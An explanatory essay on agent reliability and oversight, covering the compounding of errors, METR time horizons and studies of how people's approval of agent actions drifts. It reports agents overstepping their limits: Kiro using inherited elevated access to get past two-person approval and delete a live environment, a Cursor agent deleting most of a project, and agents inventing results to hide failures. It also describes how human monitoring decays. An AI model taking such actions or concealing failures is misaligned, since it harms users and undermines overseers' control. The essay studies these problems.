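A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, however well tools, memory and unsupervised steps reinforce one another. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability p of succeeding, regardless of earlier steps, and one failed step ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ, so an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time.

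The longest run an agent can complete at a success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which follows from setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Errors accumulate quickly over many steps, but a small gain in accuracy also greatly increases how many steps an agent can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while it is fast on long tasks. If accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 per cent, the second gain is half the size of the first, but the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success doubles both times, from 69 to 138 and then to 277.

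Whether run length compounds depends on how the error rate falls. If it falls by the same proportion every month, run length grows exponentially. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points a month, run length grows faster than exponentially, reaching 138 steps after five months and 693 after nine. The formula breaks down in the tenth month, when the error rate reaches zero. If the error rate stops falling at 0.5 per cent, run length never exceeds 138 steps. The formula alone is no reason to expect one of these patterns over the others.

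The same arithmetic explains why people check work partway through. Suppose a person reviews the 100-step job every 20 steps and has the agent redo any stretch that went wrong. Each stretch succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so the agent needs about 122 steps on average. If the person reviewed the job only at the end and the agent had to redo all of it after each failure, it would need about 273.

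### A half-life for agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives agents software tasks that people have also done, and estimates how the agents' success rate falls as tasks take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted that paper's results about as well as its original curve. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task.

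In statistics, the hazard is the chance that something that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next moment. If an agent's hazard is constant, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50 per cent time horizon is its half-life. An agent with half-life h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of four hours would complete 84 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

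This model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99 per cent success at a given task length about four years after they reach 50 per cent. If horizons doubled every four months, the wait would be about two years.

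Ord thought the fit suggested, but did not prove, that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested long runs more directly, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the accuracy of the running total fell below 50 per cent within 15 steps. A model with a steady 99 per cent accuracy per step would have taken 69 steps to fall that low.

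The models became less accurate over successive steps. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start, so length itself caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and this happened in larger models too.

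The error rate did not rise in this way for "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They also completed far more steps in one go, with GPT-5 managing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432 (both are 2025 models). If the error rate were constant, those figures would mean about one error in 3,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 600 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, but the experiment shows that the error rate can change during a run and that using a model differently can keep it from rising.

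### Repairs and uneven tasks

An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than pⁿ implies. If it errs on 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success rises from 69 to 693. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

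Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, so agents can seem to become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of eight hours. The agent fails on 29 per cent of tasks in the first hour. Of the runs that continue past it, 23 per cent fail in the second hour, and between the fourth and eighth hours the failure rate is only about 10 per cent an hour. The rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy tasks, even though the hazard of each task stays constant.

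One rough check on the half-life model is to compare an agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons. With a constant hazard, the 50 per cent horizon would be 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios between 4 and 6. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant hazard and the same 50 per cent horizon, its 80 per cent horizon would have been 93 minutes.

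Some of that gap may come from how METR fits its curve. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its standard curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks and tends to be too shallow, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduce the first by up to 35 per cent and increase the second by up to 100 per cent. If both of the largest changes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 50 per cent horizon to its 80 per cent horizon would be about 3.5, close to Ord's prediction.

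In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton reanalysed the data using curves in which the hazard can rise or fall. He found that it fell for leading models and fell faster for people. Ord changed his mind the next month, concluding that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the data Hamilton and Ord used can't show whether the hazard is constant within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Under Zhao's model, a ratio above 4 between the two horizons is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

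Zhao's alternative is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls as work proceeds, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed than the long one, because the agent has to get through the first minutes, when the hazard is highest, twice. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed.

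In METR's public data, Zhao found no model for which repeated runs gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next point in a task after succeeding so far. For the five leading models in the original release, the runs pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't verify. Even a real rise could mean that errors build on one another, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To find out which, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

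The half-life model is still useful for rough estimates, but it is weakest at very high success rates. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95 per cent horizon confidently.

### METR's horizons and their limits

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 50 per cent horizons have risen from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 per cent horizon every 204 days. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. At 188 days, a horizon grows almost fourfold in a year, and at 129 days, sevenfold.

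This is some of the best evidence that anything related to agents' autonomy has grown exponentially. If the half-life model holds, the chance of failure per hour of human work has been halving at the same pace.

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR has little evidence of where they would start to fail. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

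How METR analyses the data matters more as models approach that limit. In March 2026 it reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of earlier models by less. In May it warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

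Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if these estimates were systematically wrong by as much as people's times usually differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate.

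However, a tenfold increase in human time may not always represent the same gain in skill. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate that tasks become only slightly harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and much harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell in the easy range, so the later gains may be more impressive than they look on the chart.

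The title of METR's 20 November 2026 update states its main conclusion: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

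That weakness matters because most of the older tasks were self-contained and easy to score automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports 46 per cent success without human help in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on such real work are growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

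### Why authority can stay flat while the horizon doubles

METR tests agents that already have permission to run. A longer horizon in those tests can justify giving deployed agents more authority, but someone still has to grant it. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a horizon is measured by how long the task would take a human, and a turn by how long the agent runs.

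Caution can be a sensible choice when errors are expensive. Say a company has an agent prepare a batch of supplier payments, a job that would take a person an hour. An employee can check the batch for $50 before the money leaves, and would catch any mistake. The check is worth paying for as long as the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is more than $50. With the half-life model, the expected loss per batch without a check is:

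| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of failure on a one-hour job | If a mistake costs $100 | If a mistake costs $1,000 | If a mistake costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.6% | $6 | $56 | $561 |
| 24 hours | 2.8% | $3 | $28 | $285 |
| 48 hours | 1.4% | $1 | $14 | $143 |
| 96 hours | 0.7% | $1 | $7 | $72 |
| 192 hours | 0.4% | under $1 | $4 | $36 |

If a mistake costs $100, the company never needs the check. If it costs $1,000, the company can drop the check after one doubling of the horizon. If it costs $10,000, the check stays worthwhile until the fourth doubling, which takes about 17 months if the horizon doubles every 129 days. During that time, the agent becomes far more capable, but its authority over payments doesn't change.

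The wait could be longer, because the half-life model may underestimate failures on short jobs. METR's original curve puts Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate at 20 per cent on tasks about one-eleventh as long as its 50 per cent horizon, while the half-life model predicts about 6 per cent. The agent's authority could also stay the same indefinitely. Suppose that each time the horizon doubles, the company doubles the value of the payments in each batch, though the job still takes a person an hour. A mistake is then about half as likely but costs twice as much, so the check is worth about as much as before.

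Unnoticed mistakes are especially damaging. If the agent saves the wrong bank details for a supplier who receives $2,000 a week, the company loses $2,000 if someone finds out after one payment and $20,000 if they find out after ten. When people check less, they find mistakes later, so giving the agent more authority can itself increase the damage from each mistake. This works against the feedback loop in which success leads to less checking. Mistakes can also be hard to notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an account of OpenAI's findings, reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

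Repair doesn't help with actions that no one can undo. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps, and a tenth of those errors are irreversible, such as sending money to a fraudster. Even if it repairs every other mistake, its chance of success falls to 99 per cent after about 10 steps and to 50 per cent after about 693. METR's horizons are weak evidence about this kind of work. Witkin's critique of the benchmark, *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing".

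A company can also reduce the cost of mistakes, for example by holding payments for a day before they go out or capping each batch so that no mistake costs more than $1,000. With the cap, the check would stop being worthwhile at a horizon of 24 hours instead of 192, three doublings sooner, with no change in the agent's reliability.

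## Why people approve more over time: trust, habit and permissions that stay in force

The company in the payments example stops checking once a check costs more than it saves. Few people who use agents do that calculation, but many check less as the months go by. Some trust the agent because they have watched it succeed, some have got used to clicking yes, and some are no longer asked because a permission they gave weeks ago still applies.

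Trust, habit and permissions that stay in force all let an agent do more with fewer human checks, so a count of approvals can't show which is the cause. They differ in how a change in circumstances affects scrutiny, the attention a person gives a request before approving it.

| What happens | If the cause is trust | If the cause is habit | If the cause is a standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
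| The agent makes a risky or unfamiliar request | The person reads it closely | The person clicks yes | No request appears if an old rule covers it |
| The person notices a mistake | Checking rises until the record is good again | Little lasting change | No change until someone edits the rule |
| A worse model replaces the agent | Checking rises once mistakes show | No change | No change |

### How fast a clean record earns authority

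A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how trust could widen an agent's authority. A manager has no idea how often an agent fails, so she treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior, in statistics). After n runs without a failure, the expected chance that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2). If she accepts an expected loss of c dollars per run, she can let the agent put c(n + 2) dollars at risk. With c at $10, her limits are:

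| Clean runs so far | Expected chance of failure | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $20 |
| 8 | 10% | $100 |
| 98 | 1% | $1,000 |
| 998 | 0.1% | $10,000 |

Each clean run adds $10 to the limit, so authority grows linearly with experience. In percentage terms the growth slows, from 10 per cent at the ninth clean run to 1 per cent at the 99th. A more optimistic manager, who starts as if she had already seen 50 clean runs, sets the first limit at $520 but still raises it by $10 after each clean run.

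Authority grows exponentially only if a higher limit also brings proportionally more runs to learn from. Say the company gives the agent one run a week for every $100 of its limit. At $1,000 the agent does ten runs a week and its limit rises by $100, while at $2,000 it does 20 and the limit rises by $200. The limit grows by 10 per cent a week and doubles in a little over seven weeks. This growth stops when the agent is handling all the company's payments. It also continues only if the manager learns about riskier work from the extra runs, and a hundred clean payments of $100 to regular suppliers show little about a $10,000 payment to a new one.

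One failure after 98 clean runs raises the expected chance of failure from 1 per cent to 2/101, or nearly 2 per cent, and cuts the limit from $1,000 to $505. The agent needs 99 more clean runs to get back to $1,000. After k failures in N runs, the expected chance of failure is (k + 1)/(N + 2). If the agent does fail once in every hundred runs, the estimate settles near 1 per cent and the limit near $1,000, however long the agent and manager work together. After that, the limit rises only if the agent becomes more reliable or the manager is willing to lose more.

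Agents are becoming more reliable, which raises that ceiling, but a track record takes time to build. To justify a limit of $100,000, the manager would need 9,998 clean runs, or about two years and nine months at ten runs a day. The vendor will probably have replaced the model several times by then, and she would have to decide how much of the earlier models' record counts for the current one.

### Delegation between people

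In economics, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overloaded superior who has no time to study the options tends to accept whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate gains real authority while the superior keeps formal authority. The same happens when someone approves an AI agent's requests without reading them.

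In one model of repeated delegation, by Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), a superior promises a subordinate more authority later in return for good choices now. Depending on how the early choices turn out, the subordinate's authority can end up permanently broad or permanently narrow. In another, by Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), the subordinate tends to lose autonomy over time. Economic theory therefore gives no general reason to expect delegation to keep widening. These models also assume that the subordinate wants authority and behaves better to get it, which may not be true of a coding agent. If the agent works equally well whether or not it is promised more authority, the only reason left to give it more is evidence from its record that it is reliable.

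### Letting an agent draft an email, and letting it send one

In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how people's comfort with delegation changed over two days. They built an agent that arranges speakers for a university seminar. It tracks who has replied, proposes the next step, drafts the emails, and stops to ask when a reply falls outside the user's rules, such as a request to appear by video. Ten people, all daily users of generative AI, used it to fill four dates with four simulated speakers and rated their comfort on a seven-point scale.

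Participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, which was still lower than their initial comfort with drafting alone. For emails that ask a speaker to clarify something, comfort with sending did not change significantly. One participant explained that such messages usually fall outside the plan, so she would want to check them herself.

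This fits earned trust better than habit, because people relaxed most about routine messages and kept watching where a mistake would embarrass them. But the agent also learned from their edits, so its drafts got closer to what they wanted, and the study can't separate the effect of growing trust from that of better drafts. No real speaker received a bad email in the experiment. Long and colleagues also ran three real deployments of four to 12 days with two organisers, who kept the right to approve every action. The ratings show how people felt about delegating, but the deployments didn't test whether the organisers would give up that right.

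### Seven months of code review

Habit should show up among people who make the same decision many times. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among programmers who review code written by agents. An agent submits its changes as a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. A human reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or just comment. The data cover about seven months of 2025 and projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more pull requests from agents.

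They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earlier half with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews. Between the first tenth and the last tenth, approvals rose more, from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and requests for changes halved from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

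Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the words in those comments fell by 28 per cent. Yu and colleagues at one point say that commenting fell by 28 per cent, but that figure refers to words. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556). Those whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before.

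Yu and colleagues read the correlation as a sign of habit. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That is doubtful, since a good record is also a reason to inspect less, and they concede that some of the drop in effort may be rational. A more basic problem is that reviewers often comment to point out faults. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who read every line as carefully as before would still approve more and comment less, and those who received the most improved code would show the largest change in both. This would produce the same correlation without any loss of attention.

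The study weakens several other explanations. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just approving easier work. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient in general. Among people who reviewed both ag\
ents' and humans' pull requests in the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July, while approval of humans' fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Yu and colleagues also find that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the calendar date does. That result is less secure, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and separating the two effects depends on people having reviewed more often at some times than at others.

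Workload is another possible explanation. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had longer queues. The figure doesn't measure how long they spent reading each request.

Approvals rose as reviewers gained experience with agents, but the data do not show how much of the rise was a mistake. The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, they approved less than half the time, far less often than someone who had stopped reading would.

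### What developers say about permission prompts

A permission prompt may ask about a single command and interrupts someone who is waiting for an agent to continue, whereas a pull request contains finished work that a reviewer may have hours to look at. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Nearly half (47.7 per cent) said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the real share is probably higher, because respondents were judging themselves.

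One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, which fits the table's description of habit. Other answers fit trust better. More than three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 31.8 per cent said they watch an agent less after it has performed reliably. Deadlines also matter, and an interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he wouldn't read anything. Someone in a hurry might go back to reading carefully the next day, unlike someone who has lost the habit.

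People who intend to read risky requests closely may still approve them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

The approval prompt may be part of the problem, because it shows a command without explaining the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them. Human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run, and reading the prompt more carefully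 wouldn't reveal that code.

### Testing attention with planted dangers

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Salerno and colleagues quote. In August 2026 Anthropic put the share at 97 per cent. If both figures count the same kinds of prompt, the refusal rate has fallen from 7 per cent to 3 per cent. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if only one in a hundred deserved a refusal.

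A better test is to plant requests that everyone ought to refuse. The developer blog Hyrax reports that in such a test by Anthropic, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

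This is stronger evidence of habit than the record of code reviews. The testers chose the dangerous commands, so better agents can't explain why people refused fewer of them. The classifier's steady rate also suggests that the later commands weren't harder to spot. But fatigue could produce the same decline, and a decline within one session may reverse after a night's sleep. The test also came from a company that was about to replace these approvals with its own product.

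People don't approve everything this way. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject many of them because they want something else, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. A plan comes once and sets out what the agent will do for the next hour, while a command prompt may be the fortieth that day.

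Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this fatigue as a reason for letting a model approve actions. Before auto mode, users tired of prompts could either confine the agent to a sandbox, which needed new configuration for each new capability, or switch off every check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds the practical reason that an agent that asks before every file change or command can't be left alone with a large task.

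Auto mode also moves some of the checking to a later stage. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. People who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues have about a quarter more pull requests from them to review.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a potential feedback loop in which people's review of an agent's work can get weaker with each round of training. An agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person approves quickly. As the agent takes over more of the work, the person loses the practice and knowledge needed to judge it. The developer counts the quick approvals as successes and trains the next version on them. That version learns to produce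 what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and its users look even less closely. The evidence for the different parts of this loop is uneven.

Researchers have measured how people lose attention when overseeing agents. Besides the planted commands, Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

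The loss of skill is mostly inferred from other kinds of automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity, but those people weren't supervising an agent. The closest evidence is a study by Balepur and colleagues, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, in which students with coding agents got more of their initial tasks done but understood the code less well. Failing to understand one program doesn't show that a student is losing the ability to understand programs, which would take months of observation to detect.

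No one has shown that careless approvals teach agents to invite more carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them, and on experiments in which agents hid failures by inventing results or files. Neither shows that tired supervisors' approvals caused the behaviour. To test the link, researchers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones. They could then compare how many planted errors new reviewers catch in each copy's work.

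Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions partway through a plan. But people can also adapt by having a classifier check the actions for them, as Claude Code's users have begun to do. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked more commands than people did and wasn't subject to fatigue. Someone still has to notice if the classifier starts to fail, and that person will get even less practice at judging commands.

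### How one permission comes to cover other tasks

A standing permission can extend an agent's authority even when the user is paying attention. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested permission to run a command and offered not to ask again about "sed -i", which edits files in place. A user who accepts is thinking of that one word, but the permission also covers later edits made with the same command, including edits to files unrelated to the task.

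Permissions set by location have the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. In the collection that Zhong and colleagues studied, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

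Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, call this overextension of delegated authority, meaning that permissions given for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. Their main example is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 Amazon assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and it inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the normal requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer had received that access for their own job, and no one had decided that an agent should have it too.

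Wang and colleagues drew their cases from two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against its news reports and dropped 255, mostly because the system wasn't an agent, no harm had occurred or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and a person. Of the remaining 695 cases, 44 involved overextension. A person was involved in each action the system took in 16 of them, and the agent had more autonomy in the other 28.

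That makes 3.5 per cent of the low-autonomy incidents and 11.6 per cent of the high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues warn against reading such differences as rates in real use, since the databases contain only failures that someone noticed and publicised. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 overall. And the low-autonomy cases are mostly about data. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

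Few people keep track of what they have allowed. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, and 57.9 per cent of the survey respondents wanted lasting records of what their agents did. Keeping track gets harder as permissions build up, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and email anyone can leak the records. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, though most pairs will be harmless.

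Still, the list of permissions doesn't grow without limit. Developers usually add a rule because a prompt has interrupted their work. Once rules cover the common commands, few prompts remain, so developers have little reason to add more until they take on a new tool or a new kind of task. Many also rule out some permissions altogether. In the same survey, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1 per cent would never give it full control of the machine, and 22.4 per cent refuse blanket permissions of any kind.

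### Which of these can feed themselves

Each of the three mechanisms levels off when it works alone. Trust stops rising when it matches the agent's reliability, attention can't fall below zero, and new permissions become rare once the old ones cover most of the work. Growth could continue if the mechanisms act together, particularly through habit's effect on trust.

In the trust model, the manager's limit settled at $1,000 for an agent that fails once in a hundred runs, assuming she notices every failure. If she notices only half, the agent seems to fail once in 200 runs, and her limit rises to $2,000. Her expected loss per run is then $20, twice what she meant to accept. If she notices one failure in 20, the limit rises to $20,000 and the expected loss to $200. If she notices none, the limit rises by $10 with every run and never settles.

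Wider authority can in turn reduce the number of failures she notices. If she has an hour a day for reviewing, she can spend three minutes on each of 20 requests, but only 15 seconds on each of 240. She misses more, so the record looks cleaner, which justifies raising the limit further. No study has measured this whole loop on agents. Anthropic's test shows that attention falls as prompts accumulate, but it does not show whether the people who missed dangerous commands later gave their agents more authority.

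Large losses work against the loop because they are harder to overlook than small ones. Authority that grows in this way is therefore likely to rise until a failure too large to overlook, and then fall sharply. According to Wang and colleagues, the outage in China was at least the second such disruption at Amazon within months, and the company tightened its review rules only afterwards. After a failure like that, people who have been approving requests without reading them can start reading them again the same day, but their saved permissions stay in force.

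## What usage records of AI agents show

Companies that sell agents log how long each agent runs, which actions its users approve and when they stop it. These logs cover far more people than any survey or experiment, but they don't show whether someone approved an action out of trust or habit. Four company studies from 2026 use these logs.

Anthropic published the first of the four studies in February, using millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. In March, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an edition of the company's Economic Index, compared newer and longer-standing users of its chat product, Claude.ai. Two more studies followed in June. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz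 and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use OpenAI's Codex. None of the four studies shows how a fixed group of users changed over time.

### The longest turns and the typical turn

Claude Code's turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic found that nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable as the median. A developer who sends the agent 50 messages a day would see a turn that long about once in 20 working days.

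Growth from 25 to 45 minutes in three months implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. Over the next six weeks, the figure fell to about 42 minutes, according to the February study. At the earlier pace, it would have risen to about 60 minutes.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also depends heavily on who is using the product. Suppose half of heavy users' turns last more than 7.5 minutes, a quarter more than 15, an eighth more than 22.5, and so on, while nobody else's turns exceed 20 minutes. If heavy users account for 1 per cent of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If their share rises to 4 per cent, it is 40 minutes, even though nobody lets the agent run for longer than before. An influx of beginners lowers the percentile, which may have contributed to the fall after January.

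The length of a turn also depends on how fast the model writes. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing to 18 minutes.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. The share doubled while the number of sessions rose fifteenfold, so each further session added less than the one before. If the share rises by the same amount each time a user's sessions double, it rises about 5 percentage points per doubling and would reach 60 per cent only after 11,250 sessions, or nearly eight years at four sessions a day.

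The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such people may have preferred auto-approve from the start. If 20 of 100 beginners were enthusiasts who auto-approved 60 per cent of their sessions, and the other 80 were cautious people who auto-approved 10 per cent, the average would be 20 per cent. If most of the cautious people then used the product less or gave it up, so that enthusiasts made up 60 per cent of those who reached 750 sessions, the average in that group would be 40 per cent, even though nobody had started auto-approving a larger share of their sessions.

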